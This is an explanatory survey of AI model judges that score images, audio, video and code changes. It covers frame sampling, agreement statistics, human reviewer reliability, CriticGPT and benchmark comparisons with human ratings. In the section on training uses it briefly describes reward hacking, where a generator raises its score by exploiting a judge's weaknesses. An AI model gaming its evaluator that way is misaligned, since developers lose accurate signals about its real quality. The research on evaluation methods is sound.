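# Model judges for images, audio, video and long code: how well they track human intent

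## What a model judge does and what it perceives

A model judge is an AI model that scores, compares, accepts or rejects the output of another AI model, the generator. The first model judges evaluated text. Current ones also evaluate images, speech, video and changes to software, and developers rely on them because human review of such outputs is slow and expensive. A verdict is useful only to the extent that it reflects human intent, which is what the person who requested the output wanted. Researchers cannot observe intent directly, so they approximate it with the text of the request and careful human judgements of the result.

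*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 239 requests for videos of 8 seconds to 15 minutes, which the agents had to produce by writing code. A request might ask for a ten-minute narrated lesson in which certain formulas appear on screen, the worked examples come in a set order, and the narration matches the picture. Each request came with an average of about 54 pass-or-fail checks. For a video that recreates a level of Super Mario, one check passes only if Mario visibly grows after touching the mushroom. A full set of videos from one agent would run for 11.1 hours. Three panels of model judges did the checking.

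A prompt is an imperfect guide to intent. Diao and colleagues kept only 152 of 484 prompts that people had written for code-based video tools. They rejected the others most often because the prompt relied on material that nobody had supplied. They then rewrote their source material into full specifications that fix facts, order and timing. A judge can check a video against such a specification, but the specification contains decisions that the original user never made. Short prompts also leave much unspecified. In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 300 real prompts for video generators. Over 70% were under 20 words long, and many did not mention sound. The generators added voiceovers or background music anyway, so the judge had to decide whether the user would have wanted them.

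### Three uses

Benchmark builders use judges to rank generators, averaging the verdicts over many outputs. They therefore need system-level agreement, which is how closely the judge's ranking of the generators matches people's. A judge whose scores are off by a point in random directions can still rank generators well over 200 videos because the errors cancel out, but averaging does not remove errors that always favour the same generator.

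A second use is to accept or reject single outputs, such as the one lesson the teacher asked for. Averaging can't offset the judge's errors here, so the relevant measure is item-level agreement, which is how often the judge and people agree on one output or one pair. The judge can accept a wrong output (a false success) or reject a right one (a false alarm), and these mistakes have different consequences.

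Developers also use the judge's score as a reward for training the generator, which makes the judge a reward model. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the reward for training a video-making agent. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92.0% of 600 pairs of videos, but on only 72% of pairs in the category that tests procedural knowledge. During training, a generator can also raise its score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking.

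### What reaches the judge

**Images.** A vision-language model takes images or video frames together with text. It typically cuts each picture into small square patches, which an encoder turns into lists of numbers, often merging neighbours. The model handles the results as tokens, the same units it uses for text. The number of tokens limits how much detail they can carry. Google's *Media resolution* documentation for Gemini gives a default of 1,120 tokens for a still image and 70 for a video frame. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, that averages one token per square of about 43 pixels a side for a still image and 172 for a video frame. These squares are only a rough guide, because tokens mix information from across the picture, but a malformed hand on a distant figure can fit inside one. *Artifact-Bench* (2026) gives this compression as a likely reason why models overlook small local defects.

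The people who build a judge may shrink the picture further. In *CodingVBench*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) capped the longer side of each frame at 448 pixels. At that size, a 1920-by-1080 frame keeps about 5% of its pixels, and text 20 pixels tall shrinks to under 5 pixels.

Even when a judge receives an image intact, the image may have little influence on its verdict. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, once with the image and once without. Without the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. The judges mostly favoured the more informative answer, which they could identify from the text alone. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect may differ in size for current ones.

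**Video.** Software first picks frames from the file, usually at even intervals. It shrinks and encodes them, puts them in time order, often with timestamps, and adds the request and the judging instructions. Using every frame would take too many tokens. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, or 1.26 million tokens at 70 tokens per frame. In the work by Diao and colleagues, two of the panels received the whole file with sound, at 4 frames per second for videos up to 150 seconds and at lower rates for longer ones. The vision model in the third panel received between 24 and 300 frames, and 300 frames from a ten-minute video is one every two seconds.

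Suppose the picture breaks up for half a second at a random point in the lesson. With one frame every two seconds, the chance that a frame lands on the glitch is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. The other 75% of the time, the judge receives no trace of it. It would miss all of five separate glitches 24% of the time (0.75^5). The table gives the same calculation for other sampling rules, along with the number of tokens the picture uses at Google's default.

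| Frames from a ten-minute video | Spacing | Chance that a frame lands on a half-second defect | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 86 s | 0.6% | 560 |
| 256 | 2.3 s | 21% | 17,920 |
| 300 | 2 s | 25% | 21,000 |
| 600 | 1 s | 50% | 42,000 |
| 2,400 | 0.25 s | 100% | 168,000 |

The 256-frame row uses the maximum frame count for most of the tests in Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*. The eight-frame row uses Zhu and colleagues' setting, which suits short clips much better than long ones. In a five-second clip, eight frames are 0.7 seconds apart, and at least one shows the same defect about 70% of the time.

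A judge may miss a defect in a video even when it sees a frame from the defective moment. A half-second freeze or motion that runs backwards looks normal in any single frame. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving the judge GPT-6.1 Sol one, four or eight frames per video. They reversed ten videos that fulfilled their requests and counted a success when the judge accepted the original and rejected the reversed copy. The judge succeeded on none of the ten pairs with one frame and on all ten with four. When the edit instead removed a contact, such as a ball reaching its target, the judge succeeded on 4 of 10 pairs with four frames and 7 of 10 with eight. Over 359 ordinary videos, however, its agreement with human labels rose only from 91.1% with one frame to 92.7% with eight.

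That last figure helps interpret *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), where judge scores changed only slightly between 8, 4 and 2 frames per second. If the judgment depends on a brief moment in only a few of a test set's videos, the average score will barely change with the frame rate, even if the scores for those few change a lot.

More frames do not guarantee better perception either. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models with questions about brief events, a task that differs from judging but draws on the same perception. Of 609 decisive events timed in a sample of 300 videos, 87.7% lasted a second or less. The best model answered 39.6% of all questions correctly. Sampling more frames helped some models, but errors remained in cases where human reviewers found the sampled frames sufficient. Liang and colleagues found that their judge, the open model Qwen3-Omni, tracked human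 ratings of video quality best at 3 frames per second, with no gain at higher rates. They suspect that training on low frame rates left the model unable to use the extra frames.

Some designs sample frames differently depending on the question. For object permanence and similar checks, *WorldJen* (2026) spreads 16 frames over the clip. For flicker and motion, it takes every fifth frame from the first 60, on the reasoning that physical errors show most at the start of an action. At 24 frames per second, that covers two and a half seconds, so the motion check would miss a stumble in the fourth second. A newer option lets the model choose what to sample. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* describes a mode from September 2026 in which Gemini resamples selected stretches of a video at a higher frame rate. This can help a judge only if the first, coarse pass includes some sign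 of which stretch to resample.

**Sound.** An audio-language model takes sound together with text. Its encoder cuts the recording into short slices and turns them into tokens, one for every 40 milliseconds in Google's current models. A cheaper method runs speech recognition first and gives the judge a transcript. The transcript keeps the words but mostly loses tone, pauses and background noise, and the recogniser may correct a mispronounced name without marking the change.

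Many vision-language models cannot process sound. About 31% of the checks in VibeVideoBench need it, either alone or together with the picture. In their third panel, Diao and colleagues therefore had an audio-capable model handle those checks and pass its observations to the vision model as text. Liang and colleagues gave their judge only the sound when it rated how pleasant the sound was, and the sound and frames without the request when it rated synchronisation. Fine audio detail is of limited use for judging synchronisation if the frames are sparse. Frames two seconds apart will rarely show that the sound of a door slamming comes half a second before the door closes.

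**Code.** A model judging a software change usually sees a diff, which lists the lines removed and added with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose a change makes a function raise an error where it used to return an empty value. The diff can look correct even though a file outside it still checks for the empty value and now crashes. A judge with tools and access to the whole repository can search for every call to the function, open those files and run the tests. On a large codebase, it still reads only the fraction of files that its searches lead it to, so it can miss a defect in a file it didn't open, much as a video judge can miss a glitch between the frames it sees.

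Designers also deliberately withhold some information from judges. Diao and colleagues did not give their judges a video's source code, the agent's notes or the system's name, and told them not to treat on-screen claims of success as evidence.

### Scores, pairs and ties

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one output alone. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means a correct answer with a sound justification. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two outputs and can sometimes declare a tie.

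Pairwise judging is prone to position bias, a tendency to favour whichever output comes first (or second). Showing the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, tests for this. If a judge picks the same output both times for 80 of 100 pairs, and whichever output is shown first both times for the other 20, position decided those 20. Zou and colleagues recount that work on text judges documented this bias and countered it by swapping the order.

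Pointwise scores avoid that problem, but they produce ties, and how those ties are counted can change which judge comes out ahead. In Diao and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave equal scores to 46% of the video pairs for which humans had a clear preference, and Gemini 4 Argon did so for 18%. Flash matched the human preference more often when ties were left out (73.3% against 70.5%), but Argon does better if each tie counts as half right (about 67% against about 63%).

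Choosing one of two outputs also does not show that either is acceptable. The human raters in that study could answer "both bad". On pairs that received this answer, the judges' average score was 3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.83 on pairs with a clear human preference.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human ones, means little without a baseline. Guessing gives 50% in a forced choice between two outputs, but the baseline can be far higher in accept-or-reject judging. People judged 318 of Zhu and colleagues' 359 videos complete, so a rule that accepts every video agrees with them 88.6% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 92.7%, about four points higher, and accepted 20 of the 41 videos that people judged incomplete.

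Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a person each accept 90 of 100 videos and give the same verdict on 90. Two raters who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, about 0.44. In VibeVideoBench, the panels agreed with one another on 91% to 95% of checks, but their kappas were only 0.42 to 0.54 because most checks pass, which makes chance agreement high.

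For graded scores, *StudioBench* (2026), a test of generated films, uses a weighted kappa in which the penalty is the square of the gap between two scores. The penalty is 1 for scores of 4 and 5, and 16 for scores of 1 and 5. Kappa does not distinguish false passes from false rejections, and *FrontierVideo* (2026) plans to report both alongside kappa in its human study.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If people rank four generators 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge swaps the last two, S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Diao and colleagues' judges swapped one adjacent pair among nine systems, which gives 0.98, but the same averaged scores matched people on only 73% of individual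 pairs of videos.

Researchers also compute Spearman's correlation over single outputs, where it tends to be much lower. For videos from OpenAI's Sora 2, Liang and colleagues found a correlation between the judge and people of 0.35 on whether the sound fits the request and 0.02, practically no relation, on video quality.

### From text to picture and sound

Model judging began with text. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic trained a chatbot partly on the preferences of another model, which compared pairs of replies against written principles. They named the method Constitutional AI. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. They also described position bias and a preference for long answers.

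Video researchers of those years relied mostly on narrower metrics. The Fréchet Video Distance, for example, compares the statistics of a batch of generated videos with those of real ones, but doesn't measure whether the videos match the request. Vision-language models changed that because they could process the request and the picture together. Zou and colleagues describe *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2024 benchmark by Dongping Chen and colleagues, as the first step in measuring how well such models judge. *Judge Anything* extended the tests to generated video and audio in 2025.

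## How fast and how reliably people review these outputs

Researchers evaluate model judges by comparing them with human reviewers, whose speed and accuracy should be considered separately. People review some kinds of output slowly but well, and for these a model judge mainly saves time. For other kinds, people miss many defects no matter how long they take, so their verdicts are a poor standard for evaluating a judge.

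### Time and cost

A software developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the main code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite a 91% rise in review time per pull request in teams that use AI heavily. The figure comes from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* bases the figure on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, and also reports a 98% rise in merged pull requests.

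Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses a newer dataset of 22,000 developers. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Time in review rose 199.6% on average and 441.5% at the median, and teams merged 31.3% more pull requests with no review. The two datasets cover different teams and periods, so the difference between 91% and 199.6% is not a trend.

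The 2026 figures are also elapsed times. Faros took them from task-tracking systems such as Jira, where a weekend without activity can add two days to a pull request's review time. They measure how long authors wait, but not how many minutes a reviewer spends reading. Some of the increase may well come from longer reading, since the average pull request grew by 51.3%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company, whose technology chief had asked them to double their merged pull requests with AI. They did so in about ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The rate of reverted changes stayed flat. Faros, by contrast, found 3.4 times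 as many incidents per merged pull request under heavy AI use. The flat revert rate could mean that quick approvals were good enough at this company, or that nobody has noticed the defects yet.

The human attention a change gets also depends on which agent wrote it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from GitHub's Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those from Devin and Codex typically received one or two quick reviews.

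Controlled experiments measure how long people spend on the review itself. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs of 75 to 528 lines. Reviews without AI help took 42 minutes on average. In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one short ChatGPT answer. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, those reviews would cost $42 and $50. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, or about 9 cents each. The tasks differ, but the human reviews cost several hundred times as much.

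Checking one short animation takes far less time, but there are many to check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, asked models to write code that draws a physical scene, such as a ball leaving a ramp and bouncing to rest. People took about 30 hours per model to annotate eight attempts at each of 334 scenes, or about 40 seconds per attempt. Because of this workload, the team had people check every stage of training for only the smaller of its two models.

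Reviewers have to play a recording to judge it, so its length sets a minimum review time. If three raters each watched every video from the nine agents in VibeVideoBench once, they would spend about 300 hours in total. Listening tests use short clips but many listeners. If 20 people each rate 300 ten-second clips, playback alone takes nearly 17 hours of paid time.

### How often raters agree

In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labeled generated videos in two ways. They agreed 77% of the time when passing or failing single videos on a stated criterion, such as whether a body was deformed, and 55% of the time when comparing two videos. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.49 and 0.35. They imply chance agreement of about 55% for single videos and 30% for pairs, so the comparison must have offered more than two answers. Single verdicts were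 still more consistent after this correction, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

The form of the question also affects how consistently people rate videos. Lian and colleagues report that annotators for VideoScore, an earlier video judge, used a graded scale and in one trial reached a kappa below 0.1, which is close to chance. They suspect that the raters could not agree on the boundary between a 3 and a 4. Annotators for VisionReward, who used yes-or-no checklists, reached about 89% agreement. However, yes-or-no questions gain consistency partly by discarding information, since two videos that both pass can differ greatly in quality.

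*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which Le and colleagues collected five verdicts on each of 189 software patches from 35 professional developers. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62.4%. Five reviewers are less likely to agree unanimously than two. If each developer had independently departed from the majority view on 9% of patches, all five would have agreed on 62% and any two on about 84%. None of the developers maintained the software, so even a unanimous verdict was an outsider's estimate of what the project needed. Tests that compared the behaviour of patched programs later exposed errors in some patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct.

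In McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT experiment, people rated written critiques of code. They agreed most on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug, and less on whether it was complete, contained trivial complaints or described a problem that did not exist. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but disagreed less when they had a description of a known bug to look for.

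Researchers often treat agreement between people as the level a judge should reach, but this can make a judge look closer to human performance than it is. Wang and colleagues had two annotators pass or fail 2,136 animations. The annotators agreed on 87% and settled the rest by discussion. The best model judge matched the settled labels on 87.8%. When two people disagree on a pass-or-fail question, one of them matches the final label. So if discussion left the agreed labels unchanged, the average annotator matched the settled labels on 93.5% (87% plus half of the other 13%). That figure is slightly inflated because the annotators' own verdicts produced the labels, but it is a closer counterpart to the judge's 87.8%.

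### Defects that reviewers miss

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so some researchers plant defects and count how many of them reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues put 48 quality issues into their 12 programs, from duplicated code to a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of them. In other reviews, developers started from a GPT-4 review that already listed 42% of the planted issues on average, and they also found a median of 50%. They kept most of the model's comments, concentrated on the lines it had flagged and found few planted issues that it had missed. Their final reviews listed more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

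In a third condition, developers received a supposedly automatic review that named every planted issue. They kept nearly all of its comments but saved no time because they had to check each one against the code.

Security requirements that nobody has written down are especially easy to miss. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. In just two of them, the developer caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. In one, the developer noticed that the assistant's code took a user's identity from the submitted data instead of the login session, which would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. In the other, the developer asked the assistant whether there were further concerns, and it raised one the developer had not thought of. In the remaining 12, developers either did not review for security or were satisfied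 with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

Believing that code came from an AI does not necessarily make people more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reading code written by people, some of it falsely labelled "AI-generated". Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but the distances their eyes jumped, a proxy for thoroughness, barely changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score how many faults participants found, so the study does not show whether the longer looks helped. The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used this prompt, either as a requirement to check or as background.

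Reviewers' beliefs about who wrote the code can also change their verdicts. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-generated patches for each of four vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that one patch was written by a human and let them choose again. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few said its origin was the reason. If raters know which outputs come from a model, their labels can reflect a preference unrelated to the quality of the code.

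### CriticGPT and later reviewers

The CriticGPT experiment tested whether a model could find bugs that paid reviewers overlook. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written for users, then describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. In one example, the original code created several separate empty lists. The edited version repeated a single list, so changing one entry changed them all. The contractors were also supposed to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

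Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed the altered code, and they could run it and consult manuals. The same code was reviewed by ChatGPT and by CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, using a reward model that predicted which critiques contractors would rank highest. Raters who did not know the source of each critique scored it from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it identified the inserted bug and whether it reported bugs that did not exist.

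Both models caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique over the human one 63% of the time. Neither set of bugs is a neutral test. The inserted bugs closely resemble CriticGPT's training material, and the ChatGPT set leaves out bugs that people overlook, because a person had already noticed every bug in it. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models.

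The models also reported far more bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false ones. In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, deleting comments more often than adding them. The edited critiques covered serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's own and better than those of unaided contractors. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the unaided contractors'.

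One part of the project used tests to establish the right answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from two attempts at a programming-contest problem, without running any code. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce correct solutions, and the critics could not spot the bugs in the failed ones.

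CriticGPT saw short pieces of code, without the surrounding repository. Later model reviewers can open other files and run programs. The Claude models that Shen and colleagues tested could write and run their own tests, yet at every setting they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gave review agents a repository to explore and compared their comments with bugs that people had found. In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. Any human review before the merge had missed the later bugs, so an agent that catches them adds to what people find at that stage. An agent gets no credit in this comparison for catching a real bug that nobody else has found.

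In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), developers accepted 36.2% of the functional defects raised by CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, but 35.8% of the issues were false positives that somebody still had to inspect.

### Noisy labels and shared oversights

Disagreement among raters limits the score that even a perfect judge can reach. Suppose each rater is right on 87% of videos and their mistakes are independent. Two raters would agree on about 77% of videos (0.87² + 0.13²), as in the work by Lian and colleagues. A perfect judge would match any one rater on only 87% of videos, but it would match the majority vote of five such raters on 98%, because most individual mistakes cancel out. When a judge scores poorly against single labels, collecting more labels for the same items can show how much of the shortfall comes from rater error.

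Collecting more labels does not help if people make the same mistake. Suppose all five raters overlook a defect in the same 10 of 100 videos. They agree perfectly on those ten, as would fifty raters who made the same mistake. A model judge that correctly detects the defects would then score ten percentage points lower on agreement with the raters than an otherwise identical judge that misses them.

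McAleese and colleagues found signs that raters had missed problems in ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The gap may overstate how much the first raters missed, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a critique can lead people to see a problem that isn't there.

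So the right way to validate a judge depends on the task. Checking whether a ball bounces and settles in a short animation is tedious, but people do it fairly consistently, so a sample of careful human labels is a reasonable standard. For subtle bugs and unstated security requirements, it is better to use a standard that doesn't rely on a reviewer noticing the problem, such as planted defects, stronger tests or failures after release. These standards have errors too. Shen and colleagues rechecked 90 labels that came from test suites and changed 11. In eight cases the test had rejected an acceptable patch, usually because it required a detail that wasn't in the request.

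Raters choosing between two similar videos may disagree because their tastes differ. In that case, more time or better tests won't produce a single right answer.

People who review easy outputs well can also do badly on harder ones of the same kind. In the contest-code test, contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. A judge's good agreement with people on easy problems is therefore weak evidence about how well it judges hard ones.

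## Comparisons of judges with human raters on ordinary images, audio and video

In the most common test of a model judge, researchers collect typical outputs from several generators, ask people to rate them, run the judge on the same outputs and measure how well the two sets of ratings agree. They plant no defects, so the result shows how well the judge matches people on the kind of output it will usually receive. Researchers can calculate both item-level and system-level agreement from the same ratings, and system-level agreement can be nearly perfect while item-level agreement is mediocre.

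### Nine agents and 214 votes

For VibeVideoBench, Diao and colleagues showed annotators a full request and two videos, playing side by side, that different agents had made for it. The annotators did not know which agent had made which video. They could prefer either one, declare a tie or call both bad. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the clear preferences into one rating per agent. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that one agent's video beats the other's. On the Elo scale they used, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time.

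Each of the three panels scored every video from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged the results. The judges never compared two videos directly.

| Agent's model | Human rating (Elo) | 95% interval | Judges' mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1242 | 1134–1387 | 4.126 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1203 | 1111–1327 | 4.074 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1121 | 1016–1257 | 3.999 |
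| Gemini 4 Argon | 1081 | 1001–1176 | 3.989 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1022 | 900–1154 | 3.961 |
| Kimi K3 | 997 | 873–1107 | 3.864 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 905 | 792–1012 | 3.736 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 723 | 548–833 | 3.470 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 705 | 516–814 | 3.735 |

The two rankings differ only in the last two places, so their correlation is 0.98. However, the human ranking is uncertain. The published win rates and their confidence intervals imply 214 clear preferences, or about six for each of the 36 pairings of agents. The votes do not establish whether Astra or Opus ranks higher, and Argon's true place could be anywhere from second to sixth. Another 214 votes might well reverse some adjacent agents, which would change the correlation even if the judges' ranking stayed the same.

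The averaged score agreed with people on 73% of single pairs, but only about 200 pairs were tested, so that figure is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way. Agreement was 63% when the two scores differed by less than 0.2, as they did in about a third of the pairs, and 86% when they differed by 0.5 or more.

Small gaps in score mean little because the scores are unstable. Diao and colleagues re-encoded 30 of the videos without otherwise changing them, and Gemini 4 Argon scored the copies 0.12 higher on average than the originals. A developer who wants to use such scores on single videos could accept the judges' choice when the gap is wide and send the close pairs to people, but about one in seven of the wide-gap choices would still be wrong.

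### Random errors and consistent ones

A judge can be wrong on 27% of pairs and still rank generators correctly. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 60% of pairs, and the judge reverses the human preference in a random 27% of all pairs. A then wins 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 54.6% of the judge's verdicts. The errors shrink A's lead over an even split from 10 points to 4.6, but A still comes out ahead.

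The smaller lead is harder to detect. Over 1,000 pairs, the standard error of A's share is about 1.6 points, and A wins a majority more than 99% of the time. Over 200 pairs, it is 3.5 points, and A fails to win a majority about one time in nine. A researcher using this judge needs nearly five times as many pairs to be as sure of the result as with human votes.

More pairs do not help if the errors favour one side. Suppose a second judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, a much higher rate than the first judge, but all its errors favour B, perhaps because B adds background music that the judge rewards. In 15 of every 100 pairs, it picks B where people preferred A, so A's share drops from 60% to 45% and the judge wrongly ranks B first. A careful researcher might put B's lead down to chance with 200 pairs, but the false result would look certain with 10,000.

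VibeVideoBench found a milder form of the same mismatch. Excluding ties, the Gemini 3.8 Flash panel matched human preferences on single pairs slightly more often than the other two panels did. But its ranking of the nine agents correlated least with the human ranking, at 0.80, compared with 0.98 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.90 for the third panel. It gave 70% of all qualities a score of exactly 4, was more lenient than the other panels towards weaker agents, and scored its top five agents within about 0.05 points of one another.

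Even the three-panel average has a bias that the correlation of 0.98 does not show. The judges favoured GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points more often than people did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points less often. In the table, the judges score Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash almost identically, at 3.735 and 3.736, but people rated GLM 200 points higher, which implies they would prefer its video about three times out of four. A rank correlation does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the models, and GLM is ahead of Sol in both columns.

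The likely cause is that 48 of Sol's 213 playable videos have no audio track. The judges penalised this mainly in the audio score, which is one of five scores averaged with equal weight. A person who asked for a narrated lesson may find a silent one useless however good its other qualities are, and an average cannot reflect that.

### Ranking without a pass mark

Someone who needs a single video wants to know whether it is good enough, which a reliable ranking does not show. The judges gave ordinary scores to pairs that people called "both bad". Both videos scored below 3.5 in only 4% of those pairs, so judges using 3.5 as the pass mark would have accepted at least one video in the other 96%. Diao and colleagues do not report how many such pairs there were, and the number may be small.

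They also report a stricter measure, under which a video succeeds only if it fails none of its core checks. The Super Mario video, for example, fails if it misses the mushroom check, even if it passes the other 58. This measure is closer to how a user would react when something essential is missing, but the result depends on the panel. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 83.7% of tasks according to the first panel, 93.3% according to the second and 51.9% according to the third. For each judge, a developer would have to test any pass mark against people's decisions about what is acceptable.

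The usual statistics can miss this problem. Many of these studies use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. It does not change if the judge adds a point to every score. In their study of video with sound, Liang and colleagues had six doctoral students and the judge rate the same clips from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. For clips from Sora 2, the judge's scores tracked the students' most closely on whether the sound fits the request, but the judge averaged 2.5 and the students 3.8. The judge scored too high on whether sound and picture are synchronised, averaging 4.4 against the students' 3.4.

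### Meaning and appearance

Judges tend to agree with people more on whether an output contains what the request mentions than on how well it is made. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of pictures from 14 open image generators, both overall and on six separate attributes. GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose judges, correlated with people at 0.50 on whether the requested objects appear and 0.47 on their arrangement. The correlation was lower for anatomy (0.40), visual artifacts (0.35) and style (0.34).

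Only one person rated each pair, so the data don't measure how often two people would have agreed. Some of the lower correlations may therefore come from disagreement between people about style or artifacts rather than from errors by the judge.

The researchers also found that every attribute except the presence of the requested objects was strongly related to people's overall preference. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the presence of those objects was strongly related to overall preference. A judge that weights attributes this way would consistently favour generators that follow the prompt literally over those that make attractive pictures, and averaging many ratings would not remove this bias.

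It is less clear whether the judges or the raters are closer to human intent, because the raters did not write the prompts, which came from a standard test set. Someone who asked for a picture of a dog and a red bicycle may care more about a missing bicycle than a rater does who only wants to pick the nicer image.

Newer judges do better than these. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which Yushi Hu and colleagues published in late 2025, has 1,000 pairs with expert preferences for each of four tasks, including making images from text and editing them. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on about 59% of pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro on 75% to 80%. People reached over 90%, but the benchmark keeps pairs on which experts largely agreed. On an unfiltered sample, both people and judges would probably score lower.

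Robot video separates the two kinds of judgement more cleanly. Developers use generated clips of a robot or human hand at work to plan and train robots, so a clip must obey physics as well as show the task. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 such clips from ten generators. Annotators gave each clip two scores from 1 to 5, one for physical realism, ignoring the instruction, and one for how well it carried out the instruction. The two scores can differ. In one clip, a gripper looks nearly right physically (4) but doesn't finish packing (2). In another, a human hand completes an insertion (5), but the objects change along the way (3).

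Ma and colleagues then tested 29 existing judges. GPT-5.5 had the highest correlation with human ratings for carrying out the instruction, at 0.73, but reached only 0.49 for physical realism. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest correlation for realism, at 0.61. Three of the ten proprietary models, however, did slightly better on realism than on the instruction.

Missing frames do not explain the failures well. GPT-5.5's overall correlation stayed at 0.62 whether it received 2, 4 or 8 frames per second. In one clip it overlooked duplicated stickers and extra hands, which a viewer can see in a still frame. Judges also made mistakes about whether a task had been completed. VideoScore2, a model trained to score videos, gave credit for a completed task although the refrigerator door stayed shut, and Qwen3-VL-32B reported a successful placement although the bottle landed beside its target.

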